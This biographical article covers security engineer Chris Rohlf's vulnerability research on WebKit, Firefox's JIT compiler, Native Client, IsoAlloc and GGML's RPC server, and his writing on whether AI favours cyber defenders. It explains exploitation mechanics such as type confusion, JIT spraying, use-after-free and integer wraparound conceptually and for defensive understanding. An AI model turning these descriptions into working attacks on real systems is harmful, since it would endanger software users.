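# Chris Rohlf: security engineer and writer on AI and cybersecurity

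## Career from 2003 to the present

Chris Rohlf is a US-based software security engineer at Meta and a non-resident research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation in Washington. Since 2003 he has found flaws in software and built protections against them. In recent years he has publicly argued that artificial intelligence helps the defenders of computer systems more than it helps attackers.

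Rohlf's work starts with vulnerabilities, which are flaws that can be used to break a program's security. Sing (2019), in *Security Vulnerability Mitigations*, explained that they let an attacker make software misbehave to the attacker's benefit. An exploit is the code or input that does this. Finding a flaw and writing a working exploit for it are separate tasks, and many flaws never have an exploit written for them.

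Many vulnerabilities come from the way programs handle memory. In C and C++, the programmer decides how much memory to reserve and when to release it, and the language does little to catch mistakes. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes for a web address and copies in whatever address arrives without checking its length. A longer address overwrites the neighbouring bytes. If those bytes hold the location of the code the program will run next, an attacker can craft a web address that replaces it with a location of their choosing, and the program continues from there. Rohlf lists an overflow of this general kind, in how the Opera 9.5 browser read FTP addresses, on the résumé on his personal website, Root Cause.

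A program has memory safety when it reads and writes only the memory it is meant to use, and only while that memory is valid. One frequent mistake is to keep using a block of memory after the program has released it and it has been reused for something else. Memory safety errors are still common in large, well-funded products. Meta reported in *Rust at Scale* (2026) that most of the high-severity vulnerabilities it had published for WhatsApp came from memory safety problems in C and C++ code.

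An exploit mitigation makes flaws harder to exploit without fixing them, so it can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. For instance, many operating systems load a program at a different random address each time it starts. The attacker with the overlong web address then doesn't know which location to write, and a wrong guess will usually crash the program. Rohlf (2018) wrote in *Effective memory safety mitigations* that such measures make attacks less reliable and exploits more expensive to develop, but that an attacker with enough resources can still get past all of them.

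### Government work, Matasano and Leaf Security Research

Rohlf and CSET both date his start in cybersecurity to 2003. An early employer, perhaps the first, was the US Department of Defense. A 2012 speaker biography from Black Hat, which runs a series of security conferences, listed the department among the organisations he had served over the previous ten years. A fuller biography in Black Hat's *Regional Review Board* for its 2015 conference in Asia gave his post at the department as security researcher. No public source gives the dates, the branch of the department or the subject of his research.

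He then became a principal security consultant at Matasano Security in New York. Clients hire such firms to attack their software and report its weaknesses before somebody hostile finds them. This is called a penetration test, or pentest. The dates of this job are missing too. Around that time, he spoke on reverse engineering at the CarolinaCon conference in 2008 and on using the programming language Ruby for penetration testing at Black Hat in Las Vegas in 2009, though his list of talks doesn't link either talk to an employer.

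By July 2012 he had his own firm, Leaf Security Research, or Leaf SR. Black Hat billed him that summer as its president and an independent consultant when he presented an analysis of Google's Native Client, a system for running outside code safely inside a browser. None of his biographies gives the year he founded the company. The name seems to be older than the business, since the 2008 CarolinaCon talk was titled "Reverse Engineering With Leaf".

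Leaf SR specialised in vulnerability discovery and reverse engineering. Reverse engineering means working out how a program operates from its machine-readable form, without the source code its programmers wrote. It is slow, and people who look for vulnerabilities often combine it with fuzzing, which is testing a program by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer might change a few bytes of a valid image file, open the result in a browser and repeat this millions of times. Each crash suggests that some input made the program access memory it should not have. A person or, lately, an AI system then has to trace the crash back to the flaw and judge whether an attacker could use it.

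Also in 2012, by his own account, Rohlf joined Black Hat's content review board. Black Hat (2011) had set up the board a year earlier to advise on the direction of its conferences and help review and choose the material presented there. Rohlf was not among the first members. How long he stayed is a little unclear. On his résumé he writes that he has sat on the board since 2012, but in a speaker profile at Eventible, a directory of business events, he writes in the past tense that he served for nearly a decade, which would mean he left around 2021. Black Hat's *Review Board Ambassadors* now lists him as "Software Security Engineer", with no employer.

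He has also given guest lectures at the National Security Agency, the US Army, Columbia University and New York University's engineering school. He gave the lecture at the engineering school, then known as NYU Poly, in 2012 or earlier.

### Yahoo's red team

The Leaf SR team joined Yahoo in July 2014, according to Black Hat, and Rohlf went on to run Yahoo's penetration testing team from New York. Yahoo probably bought Leaf SR, because the whole team moved there and Rohlf writes in his Eventible profile that he has "built and sold a company". Leaf SR is the only company he is known to have founded. But neither he nor Black Hat names a buyer, and there is no known price or announcement of a sale, so Yahoo may have only hired the team.

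Others describe the same job as head of Yahoo's red team in New York. A red team is a group paid to attack its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The term overlaps with "penetration testing", and companies use both loosely. When people distinguish them, a penetration test examines a particular product or network within an agreed scope, while a red team imitates a real intruder, chooses its own way in and tests whether anybody notices. In *Designing Security for Billions* (2019), Facebook listed red team exercises as one of five layers of its security work, alongside safer programming frameworks, automated testing, reviews by colleagues and a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.

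Gruber (2016) quoted a *New York Times* article in which current and former Yahoo employees said that Alex Stamos, while he was the company's chief information security officer, sent red teams of employees to break into Yahoo's systems and report what they found. They also said that he clashed repeatedly with the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, over money for security. Their account illustrates a limit of red teams, which can demonstrate weaknesses but depend on others to fund the repairs. The article covered the company as a whole, so it doesn't show what Rohlf's team found or how his superiors received it.

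It is also unclear how much of the attacking Rohlf did himself. Yahoo was mainly a web company, but Rohlf (2024) wrote in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, a review of an AI hacking paper, that he had not spent time on penetration tests of web applications in over 15 years. His own web testing was therefore before about 2009, well before he joined Yahoo. At Yahoo, he presumably directed that kind of work or concentrated on other targets. He gave a keynote, "Offense at Scale", at the BSides conference in New Orleans in 2015, around the time he worked there.

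Rohlf had left Yahoo by the time he spoke to Micah Zenko, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *Hackers, Pen Tests, and Security Research*, Zenko introduced him as the "former head of Yahoo's red team in New York". The published interview has no visible date, but Zenko referred to the recent Hack the Pentagon programme, a bug bounty that the Department of Defense ran in spring 2016, so the conversation probably took place that year or soon after.

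Much of Zenko and Rohlf's conversation was about how Washington could close the gap between itself and the security community. Their examples were Hack the Pentagon and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office for bringing in commercial technology. They also discussed how organisations would cope with the security problems of the "Internet of Things", the growing number of everyday objects with sensors and network connections. Rohlf gave advice to aspiring hackers and three tips for protecting personal devices. The conversation was an early appearance before a policy audience for Rohlf, whose published work until then had been almost entirely technical.

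### Square and Meta

Rohlf's next known employer was Square, the payments company. He was there by May 2018, when, according to his résumé, he gave a talk on memory safety mitigations at a mobile security summit held by the chip maker Qualcomm. He was billed as "Chris Rohlf, Square". His title at Square, his start and end dates, and any work he did between Yahoo and Square are unknown.

Rohlf posted technical articles on his blog, *Root Cause*, from September 2015 to April 2021, including one about a memory allocator he had written (the part of a program that hands out blocks of memory and takes them back). In 2019 he also began posting about national security policy. The posts show what interested him in those years, but not who was paying him.

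The evidence for Rohlf's job at Meta is a podcast page on which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, listed him as "Security Engineer, Meta". The episode, *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, appeared on The AI Policy Podcast on 27 June 2025. He therefore joined Meta at some point in the seven years between the Square talk and that recording, and the public record does not narrow the date further. On his résumé he gives his employer as "a big tech company", and on the social network Bluesky he calls himself a software and security engineer and a CSET fellow, without mentioning Meta.

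No published work of his at Meta has been found either, nor has the name of his team or product. He writes in the Eventible profile that he has "shipped code to billions of devices and users" over 20 years. He does not say which software he means, and both Meta's products and the web browsers he studied have that reach. Meta's publications about its own security provide only general context. At WhatsApp, for example, Meta looks for risks using fuzzing, outside audits and automated analysis of source code, which are all close to the work Rohlf had done elsewhere.

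Rohlf appeared on the podcast with Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. They discussed the basics of cybersecurity and whether AI is tipping the offense-defense balance, meaning whether it helps attackers or defenders more by lowering their costs or making them more likely to succeed. They also discussed how to stop thieves from copying an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run the model.

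### The CSET fellowship

Research organisations generally use the title "non-resident fellow" for an outside expert who writes for or advises them while keeping a main job elsewhere. Pay and expected output vary. CSET has not disclosed the terms or starting date of Rohlf's appointment, but it had published an article of his on memory safety by September 2023.

Rohlf belongs to CSET's CyberAI Project, led by Andrew Lohn, a former RAND Corporation researcher who worked on emerging technology for the National Security Council staff in 2023 and 2024. According to *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026), a short biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the project studies how AI will change both attack and defence in cybersecurity. It also tries to anticipate where AI is heading by tracking things AI depends on, such as money, computing chips, algorithms and the progress of open and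 closed models. Rohlf fits the project fairly clearly, since CSET gives his main interest as the automation of offensive and defensive work, and he has written exploits, which few people in policy research have done.

Rohlf's positions at Meta and CSET raise a question about disclosure. By 2024 Meta had released several of its AI models for anyone to download, so it had a stake in whether governments would restrict such releases. In his February 2024 review, Rohlf objected to what he called the "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for cybersecurity and must be controlled. He repeated the objection two months later in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024), which criticised a second paper. Neither review names his employer or includes a notice that the views are his own, and CSET leaves Meta out of his biography.

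It is unclear from public sources whether Rohlf was at Meta when he wrote those reviews, because his start date has not been published. CSIS publicly identified him as a Meta engineer when he discussed the same issues in 2025. He has made no known public comment on how the job relates to his opinions.

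## Security research: browser flaws and memory protections

### A number in place of a font name

In late 2010 Rohlf reported a vulnerability in WebKit, the component that Chrome and Safari then used to interpret and draw web pages. It is listed as CVE-2010-4577 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The flaw was a type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another.

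Rohlf's *WebKit CSS Parser Type Confusion* (2010) describes a flaw in how WebKit read a page's style settings. WebKit kept each value in a slot that could hold either a number or a reference to text, with a label recording which. A reference to text consisted of the memory address where the text began and its length. The code that handled names of fonts on the user's computer never checked the label. If a page supplied a decimal number in place of a font name, a 32-bit browser treated the first half of the number as an address and the second half as a length. It then copied that stretch of memory into the page's style settings, where a script on the page could read it.

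Whoever wrote the page chose the number, and so chose which memory to read and how much. Rohlf read 469 bytes from the memory of Epiphany, another browser built on WebKit. He thought an attacker could in theory read a user's webmail or an open document the same way.

Chrome's developers rated the flaw "Medium" because it could only leak information. Rohlf accepted the rating but argued that leaks were becoming more valuable as more software used address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which loads programs at random addresses. An attacker who can read a program's memory can look up the addresses instead of guessing them, so a leak, he wrote, "essentially makes ASLR worthless". He also pointed out that an attacker using this flaw had to name an address to read, and a wrong choice could crash the browser, so ASLR gave some protection against the leak itself.

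The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2010-4577* describes the flaw only as a denial of service, meaning a way to crash the browser, although Rohlf had demonstrated publicly a week before the entry appeared that the flaw could be used to read memory.

### Compilers that write code inside the browser

By then Rohlf was also studying just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which turn a web page's scripts into machine code while the page runs. Operating systems try to keep writable memory separate from memory that holds runnable code, so that an attacker cannot send in data and have the processor run it. A JIT compiler needs an exception because it writes new code and runs it moments later. In June 2010, Rohlf reported on EM_386, the blog he kept until 2012, that Firefox's compiler on Windows used memory that was writable and runnable at the same time. The memory's addresses were also predictable,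 because Windows did not randomise them for that kind of memory.

Dionysus Blazakis had already shown how to abuse such compilers through "JIT spraying". The attacker's script contains many carefully chosen numbers, which the compiler copies into the machine code it generates. If a separate flaw lets the attacker make the processor start running that code from the middle, the processor can execute the numbers as instructions.

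Rohlf and Yan Ivnitskiy, a colleague at Matasano, presented a broader study in August 2011. According to Black Hat's *Attacking Clientside JIT Compilers* (2011), they compared several compilers and looked closely at Mozilla's and at LLVM, a compiler toolkit. They wrote fuzzers that followed each language's grammar, because a compiler rejects random text before its deeper code runs. They also described a vulnerability they had found in Firefox's script engine and ways its JIT compiler could help an attacker exploit it. Rohlf and Ivnitskiy (2012) returned to the subject in *The Security Challenges of Client-Side Just-in-Time Engines*, a short magazine article.

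Their presentation included a list of defences, and Mozilla tried several. In cdleary's *JIT hardening*, a Mozilla engineer recorded what they cost:

| Defence | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Memory is writable or runnable, never both at once | About 2 to 3.5% slower on two speed tests |
| Disguise the numbers that come from scripts | 2 to 3% slower on one test, almost nothing on the other |
| Place compiled code at random addresses | No visible cost |

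Those are small losses, but browser makers were competing on speed. One of cdleary's colleagues doubted that the measures added much security and thought their value was mostly in marketing. Another argued that only a sandbox, which limits what a compromised program can reach, would make the compiler secure. Mozilla eventually closed the project as incomplete.

Firefox's test version adopted the first defence in the table around January 2016, as HTML Goodies reported in *FireFox Nightly Enables W^X* (2016). Years later, in *Consider disabling code memory protection in the content process*, the Mozilla engineer jandem proposed removing it from the processes that display web pages because it slowed them down, attackers knew ways around it, and Chrome's script engine had already dropped it. Mozilla marked the proposal as done for Firefox 116. Rohlf has said that the 2011 research "aged well",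 in a comment on a 2019 link to *Attacking Clientside JIT Compilers*. That seems right about the danger, but one of the main remedies proved hard to justify.

### Native Client's two sandboxes

Google's Native Client took the sandbox approach and treated every outside program that Chrome ran through it as malicious. Rohlf knew it well before his 2012 talk. He took second place in a 2009 Google contest to find flaws in it, according to Root Cause, and in June 2011 he spent three weeks reviewing part of its source code for Google.

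Rohlf's *Google Native Client* (2012) described Native Client's inner and outer sandboxes. The inner one checked every instruction before the program started and rejected any that could reach the rest of the computer. On ordinary PC processors, instructions vary in length, so a program that jumps into the middle of one may run a different, unchecked instruction. To prevent this, Native Client arranged code in 32-byte blocks, let no instruction cross a block boundary, and forced indirect jumps to land at the start of a block. The outer sandbox was the one Chrome already put around web pages.

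In his 2011 review, Rohlf found ten vulnerabilities, none of which required defeating the instruction checker. They were in and around the "pepper proxy", trusted browser code that received requests from the untrusted program for things like sound, graphics and files. In one, the browser checked that an image's width times height stayed below about 2.1 billion, then multiplied the result by four to get the number of bytes to reserve. An image of 40,000 by 30,000 pixels passes the check at 1.2 billion, but it needs 4.8 billion bytes, and the largest value a 32-bit number can hold is about 4.3 billion. The count wraps round, like a car's mileage counter, and the browser reserves only about 505 million bytes.

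In January 2012 Rohlf and Cody Brocious wrote a fuzzer for the same code. It read Google's descriptions of each browser function and generated a program that called them with random data. The sandbox prevented their program from getting random numbers from the operating system, so a script on the page had to supply them. It also meant that they had to use the functions they were trying to break to write a log file.

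Rohlf concluded that future flaws were more likely in trusted components that handled untrusted data than in the inner sandbox. He made an exception for the newer 64-bit version, whose inner sandbox had already failed in several ways. Google had been his client, though he noted that it neither paid for nor endorsed the paper. He also predicted that later sandboxes would borrow from Native Client. Researchers still use Native Client's underlying method, software fault isolation, for this kind of work. *Mohabi* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) used it to separate Firefox's script engine from the rest of the browser.

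### IsoAlloc

Rohlf's later projects were mostly defensive. In September 2015 he adapted Chrome's PDF reader to use PartitionAlloc, Chrome's memory allocator, which keeps different groups of objects apart. In January 2016 he published changes to PartitionAlloc that made the order in which it reused memory less predictable and caught some cases where a program released the same block twice. His own allocator, Isolation Alloc (IsoAlloc), followed in March 2020. It had fewer than 1,500 lines of code and was originally inspired by PartitionAlloc.

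One of the errors it addresses is use-after-free. A simple case goes like this:

1. A program reserves 64 bytes for a customer record and stores the address in two places. A stored address is a pointer.
2. The program frees the record and clears one pointer, but the programmer has forgotten the other.
3. A stranger sends a 64-byte message. The allocator puts it in the space that has just become free.
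4. The program follows the old pointer and reads the stranger's message as a customer record. If part of the record gives the location of code to run, the stranger now controls that location.

The result is another type confusion, caused this time by a mistake about when memory is valid. IsoAlloc cannot remove the forgotten pointer, but *Isolation Alloc* (Rohlf, 2020) explains how the allocator makes steps 3 and 4 less useful to an attacker.

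When the program frees the record, IsoAlloc erases it and writes a secret value, called a canary, at each end of the block. It usually places the stranger's message in a different block, because it keeps a list of up to 255 free blocks and reuses the oldest first. Until IsoAlloc reuses the freed block, the old pointer leads to erased memory, so the attacker has not chosen what the program reads there. If the program writes through the old pointer and damages a canary, IsoAlloc detects the damage before reusing the block and stops the program. This check misses all reads, as well as writes to the middle of the block, because they leave the canaries intact.

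Waiting only postpones the reuse, but isolation can prevent the dangerous kind altogether. IsoAlloc divides memory into zones, originally of 8 megabytes, and each zone holds blocks of a single size. By default, the record and the message in the example could still share a zone, because both are 64 bytes long. To separate them, the programmer has to create a private zone for customer records, so that only another customer record can reuse the old one's space. The program might still use one customer's record in place of another's, which could be serious, but it would no longer treat a stranger's text as a record.

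IsoAlloc also surrounds each zone with memory that the program may not access, so an overflow past the zone's edge crashes the program immediately. It keeps two status bits for each block and checks them to detect when the program tries to free a block twice.

The status bits take up little memory. An 8-megabyte zone of 64-byte blocks has 131,072 of them and needs 32 kilobytes to track them, or about 0.4% of the zone. IsoAlloc also uses around 1% of small blocks as permanent canaries. Speed is the harder problem, and Rohlf did not fully randomise the order of reuse because it would have been too slow. Checking every canary at each request was also impractical, so programmers have to ask for a full check when they want one. According to Docs.rs' *libisoalloc-sys 0.3.0*, which includes a later version of the project's manual, the parts of a program that run in parallel must also take turns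 using a single shared lock, which can slow down programs that request memory often. The project's performance notes, which appear in Code Maven's *IsoAlloc Performance*, include this comment on the trade-off between security and speed: "correct code is better than endless security mitigations".

Some of the protections also depend on the attacker being unable to read memory. IsoAlloc disguises the addresses in its own records with a secret number, and Rohlf warned that an attacker who could read any address could read the secret too. The WebKit flaw of 2010 gave an attacker that ability. Rohlf's MapGuard, from July 2019, used a feature of Intel processors to let a program run its code but not read it, which makes it harder for an attacker to search the code for useful pieces. In April 2021 Rohlf added a way for IsoAlloc to detect a program reading memory before writing to it, an error that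 can expose the memory's previous contents.

IsoAlloc gained memory tagging in November 2022. It gives each block in a private zone a one-byte tag and puts a matching tag in the pointer to that block. If the program calls IsoAlloc's tag check and the tags differ, IsoAlloc stops the program. Rohlf based the idea on work by Chrome's developers and the chip designer Arm.

Rohlf's IsoAlloc follows an approach that he did not invent. Apple's *Towards the next generation of XNU memory safety* lists earlier allocators in WebKit and Chrome that separate objects by type, and Apple's *xzone malloc* describes a current one that also uses erased blocks, guard pages and memory tags. IsoAlloc is good evidence that Rohlf understood these defences well enough to build them.

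### The GGML audit

In July 2025 Rohlf examined the security of GGML's RPC (remote procedure call) server, which lets one computer hand part of an AI model's calculations to others. GGML is the mathematical library behind llama.cpp, an open-source program that people use to run language models on their own machines. The maintainers had already warned that the server was insecure and were not issuing security advisories for it. Rohlf (2025) called the audit a side project in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*.

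Existing fuzzers for llama.cpp did not cover this server. Network servers can be awkward to fuzz, but Rohlf noticed that this one's main loop would accept any open connection. His fuzzer created both ends of a connection in a single process, gave one end to the server, and sent a valid greeting followed by generated data through the other. Because everything ran in one process, the fuzzing tool could track which parts of the code each input reached and adjust the next input to reach new ones.

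The server crashed almost immediately. Some crashes came from commands in the wrong order, such as a request to copy data into a buffer that the client had never created. Rohlf judged these crashes unexploitable and wrote checks for the missing buffers. He submitted the checks under his GitHub username, struct, and the maintainers approved and merged them (struct, *GGML*, 2025). Other crashes happened because the server reserved as much memory as a message specified. He could cap the size to let the fuzzer reach deeper code, but he doubted that the same cap would work in normal use.

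He found a more interesting problem by reading the code. The server identified each buffer by its memory address and sent that address to the client. Anyone who could connect would learn where some of the server's data was in memory, which address randomisation is meant to hide. Rohlf wrote a fix that replaced the addresses with random identifiers. OpenAI's o4-mini model had sped up his analysis considerably, but it did not detect these leaks when he tried it on the same code.

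The server still had no authentication or sandbox, and it leaked addresses in other places. Rohlf also suspected worse flaws deeper in the code, and he agreed with the maintainers that nobody should expose the server to the public internet.

His suspicion looks sound given Red Hat's *CVE-2026-34159 llama.cpp* (April 2026), which records a flaw that let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Vulners' *CVE-2026-34159 llama.cpp* traces the flaw to a function that skipped its memory checks when a message gave zero as the buffer. Rohlf had dealt with missing buffers in the commands for reading, setting and copying data, but the attack used a different command, in which a missing buffer gave the attacker access to the server's memory.

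### From a flaw to a working exploit

That server had few defences. Browsers in 2012 had many more, and an attacker usually had to combine several flaws. In his Native Client paper, Rohlf discussed an exploit that a researcher known as PinkyPie had shown at a Chrome hacking contest that year. PinkyPie first tricked Chrome into loading a Native Client program from an arbitrary location, then used that program to trigger a size miscalculation in the process that controlled the graphics card. Rohlf thought the second step would have been far harder without Native Client, because the attacker would first have had to exploit a flaw in WebKit to get code running inside Chrome's sandbox.

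Each extra step makes an exploit more likely to fail. An exploit with four steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds only about 41% of the time, and a failed attempt may crash the browser and alert someone. Rohlf made a similar point in November 2011, when he reviewed a book about finding software flaws on EM_386. For each flaw, the book's author went as far as controlling which instruction the processor would run next. Rohlf wrote that by 2011 this was "just the first step to reliable code execution".

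## From memory safety to AI policy

### Policy writing in 2019

In 2019, Rohlf began to apply what he knew about exploits to national security. That January, Herbert Lin and Amy Zegart published *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*, a collection of essays on the strategy of offensive cyber operations. The security researcher Dave Aitel reviewed it on his blog, CyberSecPolitics. He took its thesis to be that people can think intelligently about cyber policy without a computer science degree or a security clearance, and he thought the book proved the opposite. Aitel then gave Rohlf space for a second review, which appeared in June.

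Rohlf's review on CyberSecPolitics was kinder. He learned a lot from the book, but he thought some contributors did not understand the systems they wrote about. In an attack, he wrote, the details are "everything". An exploit might work only if the attacker writes within 258 bytes of the end of a structure and sets particular bits correctly. Some essays described simple office networks that reminded him of a 2001 exam guide, while much of the internet in 2019 ran on huge private platforms of hundreds of small services. One contributor, Martin Libicki, wrote that the only solution after a successful attack is to redesign the system, which Rohlf thought would take an enormous effort on a platform of that size.

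He also rejected the idea that the United States could deter attacks by advertising its cyber weapons. A group called the Shadow Brokers had obtained American hacking tools and published them, so the stockpile had evidently not deterred everyone. Rohlf wanted Washington to publish the technical details of exploits that adversaries used against American interests. He concluded that a serious defence of the economy would "come at the cost of a strategic offense". A post on the same blog the day before had described part of this trade-off, saying that government hackers find it "extremely off-putting" when officials disclose the flaws they rely on, and that a government that does so will struggle to recruit and keep them.

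In November 2019 Rohlf turned to attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. According to his index of posts, he collected data from 45 chief information security officers and other security leaders on how attribution affected their defences. The index doesn't give the results, and he dropped the survey from a later version. An earlier RAND study, *The Defender's Dilemma*, found that security chiefs wanted to know the motives and methods of particular attackers but disagreed on how to use the information. The chiefs also felt that attackers had the advantage and would keep it. Rohlf later started from much the same belief when he wrote about AI.

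### Two articles in September 2023

CSET published Rohlf's explainer on memory safety for policymakers on 26 September 2023. He attributed memory safety problems to computers storing instructions and data in the same memory, a design that John von Neumann described in 1945, and to C and C++ making memory errors easy to commit. Engineers still chose these languages because they had mature libraries, produced small, fast programs and worked on nearly every processor.

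The languages probably explain more than the shared memory does. The WebKit flaw that Rohlf found in 2010 let a web page read private data without running injected code, so the attack would have worked even on a machine that kept code and data strictly apart.

Rohlf's advice in the explainer was cautious. He listed measures governments were already trying, including purchasing rules, partnerships with open-source nonprofits, and competitions to find and fix flaws with AI. None had yet succeeded. The world had billions of lines of C and C++ and too few experts to repair them, and rewriting everything would be enormously expensive. He acknowledged that attackers could bypass exploit mitigations, his own speciality, by combining several flaws. He saw more promise in hardware-enforced protections, investment in languages such as Rust, and AI that rewrites old code in safer languages.

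Three days earlier he had revisited some predictions about AI. In November 2021, when the most advanced coding assistant, GitHub's Copilot, could finish short pieces of code, he had written *AI Code Generation and Cybersecurity* for the Council on Foreign Relations. He expected such tools to improve security by writing tests that programmers often skip and by replacing custom code with well-tested libraries. He also warned that they might create flaws faster than people could find them.

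In *AI Code Generation and Cyber Security Retrospective* (2023), Rohlf tried both ideas on OpenAI's GPT-4. He asked it for a fuzzer for a widely reused function that reads web requests, and within seconds he had most of a working one. This was a fairly easy test, because the function was probably in the model's training data. He then gave it a short C function for reversing a string. He was pleased when GPT-4 told him the standard C library already had a better version, but the C standard has no such function. Some compilers add one, so code that relies on it could fail to compile elsewhere.

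Rohlf concluded that AI had not yet helped unskilled attackers much and held more promise for defenders. He added that this "may not always be true".

### Why defenders might gain more

He developed the argument in two short essays, *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma* (2024) and *The definition of cyber "defense"* (2025). He argues that attack currently takes fewer resources than defence. Both sides can use the same AI models to find flaws, but defenders stand to gain more because engineers can use the models to remove flaws before a product ships.

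The difference in cost does not prove this by itself. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on defence and a criminal group spends $10,000 attacking it. If AI halves both costs, the company saves far more money but still spends a hundred times as much as the group. AI changes the balance only if it gives defenders something they need and attackers don't. Rohlf's best candidate is skilled labour. He wrote in 2023 that defending a complex system takes many skilled people and attacking one does not.

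That is truer of some attacks than others. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, can use one old flaw against every company that has failed to fix it. The browser exploits that Rohlf described in 2012 required rare expertise, and AI could save attackers a lot of work there too. In his 2024 essay, he expected AI to raise costs particularly for cheaper crime. He thought better defences would make ransomware less profitable, but that the most capable attackers would adapt.

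There is good evidence that the same models can serve both attackers and defenders. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) warned that AI was speeding up attacks, but two of its examples came from work done for defenders. The company XBOW had submitted over 1,000 new vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a service that passes such reports to the software's owners. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seven teams' systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. Rohlf's opinion of the models also rose. In 2023 he credited them with finding flaws in simple code, in limited cases. In February 2025, after trying OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a small test program, he called reasoning models "a game changer" for code analysis.

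In his essay on the definition of defence, Rohlf complained that people who write about AI governance often use "defenders" to mean only the staff who monitor running systems and respond to attacks. He wanted to include the engineers who look for flaws while writing the code, since they can prevent a vulnerable product from reaching users. He warned that regulators who forget these engineers might restrict the tools they need while "doing nothing to prevent offensive uses".

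The wider definition is sensible, but the last claim goes too far. A restriction could slow some attackers, and a developer can give a model to chosen defenders first, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### Adoption, new flaws and rival states

Rohlf did not think a defensive advantage was certain. Even the best defences fail if people use them badly or don't adopt them, though he thought partial adoption could deter less sophisticated attackers. He also allowed that AI models might "produce more attack surface than they secure".

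Much of the 2024 essay concerns the security dilemma that would arise if defenders did gain the advantage. A security dilemma occurs when one state strengthens itself for protection and others, unable to tell whether it plans to attack, respond by arming. Small states can now break into American organisations at little cost. If AI made such break-ins many times more expensive, these states would lose a cheap source of intelligence. They would also have reason to suspect that a system built to find flaws in American software was finding flaws in theirs. Rohlf feared that they would race to build or steal similar systems, and that the conflict could spread beyond computers.

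He suggested international cooperation and new norms for the use of AI. These might reduce misunderstanding, but a state that has lost access to American networks still has a grievance.

Rohlf also thought that whichever state dominated AI chips and expertise might gain a nearly permanent lead. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and to protect such a lead, researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had proposed chips that would need a digitally signed licence to carry out certain work. Rohlf (2024) had already compared this proposal to the copy protection on films and music.

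His main concern was how hard the controls would be to break. If all the chips shared one memory safety flaw, a single exploit would unlock them all. If each chip held its own secret key, and extracting the key took special equipment, an attacker would have to repeat the extraction for each chip. The chips would be in the adversary's hands and difficult to update, so the design would have to be "near perfect". Rohlf also objected to the controls' underlying assumption that larger models are more dangerous, because people almost never backed it with data.

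In October 2025 Rohlf gave guest lectures on AI, cybersecurity and national security at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins. A month later he published what he called "quick thoughts" on an "Agentic Sufficiency Curve" for AI agents, which are models connected to tools that they can use over many steps. He suggested that for any given kind of problem, there is a point at which a country has enough specialised chips to run the models. After that, the limit is the supply of ordinary processors that drive the agents. For instance, an agent looking for flaws in a program may need to use ordinary processors to build and run it thousands of times.

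The idea is hard to reconcile with his earlier prediction of a nearly permanent lead, because a country past the threshold would gain little in that field from more advanced chips, and its rivals could catch up by reaching the threshold too.

### What happened in 2026

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the clearest success so far for defenders using AI. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes part of Mozilla's announcement. Working with Anthropic, Mozilla first scanned the browser with Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Firefox 150 then included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in Mozilla's first evaluation of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

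Mozilla (2026) issued an advisory for that release on 21 April. The first bug it lists is a use-after-free, the kind of error IsoAlloc tries to contain. Anthropic's researchers found the bug using Claude. In TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

Mozilla had unusual advantages. Anthropic had given the model to only a limited number of companies, and Firefox normally updates itself. Mozilla was also fixing flaws in a browser that people were already using, whereas Rohlf's argument relies heavily on catching flaws before release.

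AI had recently been making defenders' work harder, too. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's engineers recalled that only months earlier, open-source projects had mostly seen AI-written bug reports as "unwanted slop". Anyone could produce a plausible but false report in moments, which a maintainer then had to spend time checking.

Other companies were soon fixing large numbers of flaws. According to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026), Oracle fixed 1,449 in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month and credited AI for the surge.

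Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, examined in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* whether this increase in discoveries was leading to more attacks. He identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. The number of published CVEs grew by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited grew by 10%.

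These figures are encouraging, but they leave out much of what worries Rohlf's critics. They show what happened to flaws after somebody reported them and credited AI. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to announce it, so the 1.3% can't show how often attackers use these tools. The figures are also early, since the main AI bug-hunting programmes only started in April and May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

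Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic said in May that Claude had produced 23,019 findings, and it opened a public ledger with 1,611 entries. In the *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, Garrity counted only 27 patches for those entries by 21 July. That count may be too low, because The Next Web reported that 126 of the entries had become published CVEs, and vendors usually publish a CVE when they have a fix. Even with 126 fixes, about 92% of the entries would have no known fix.

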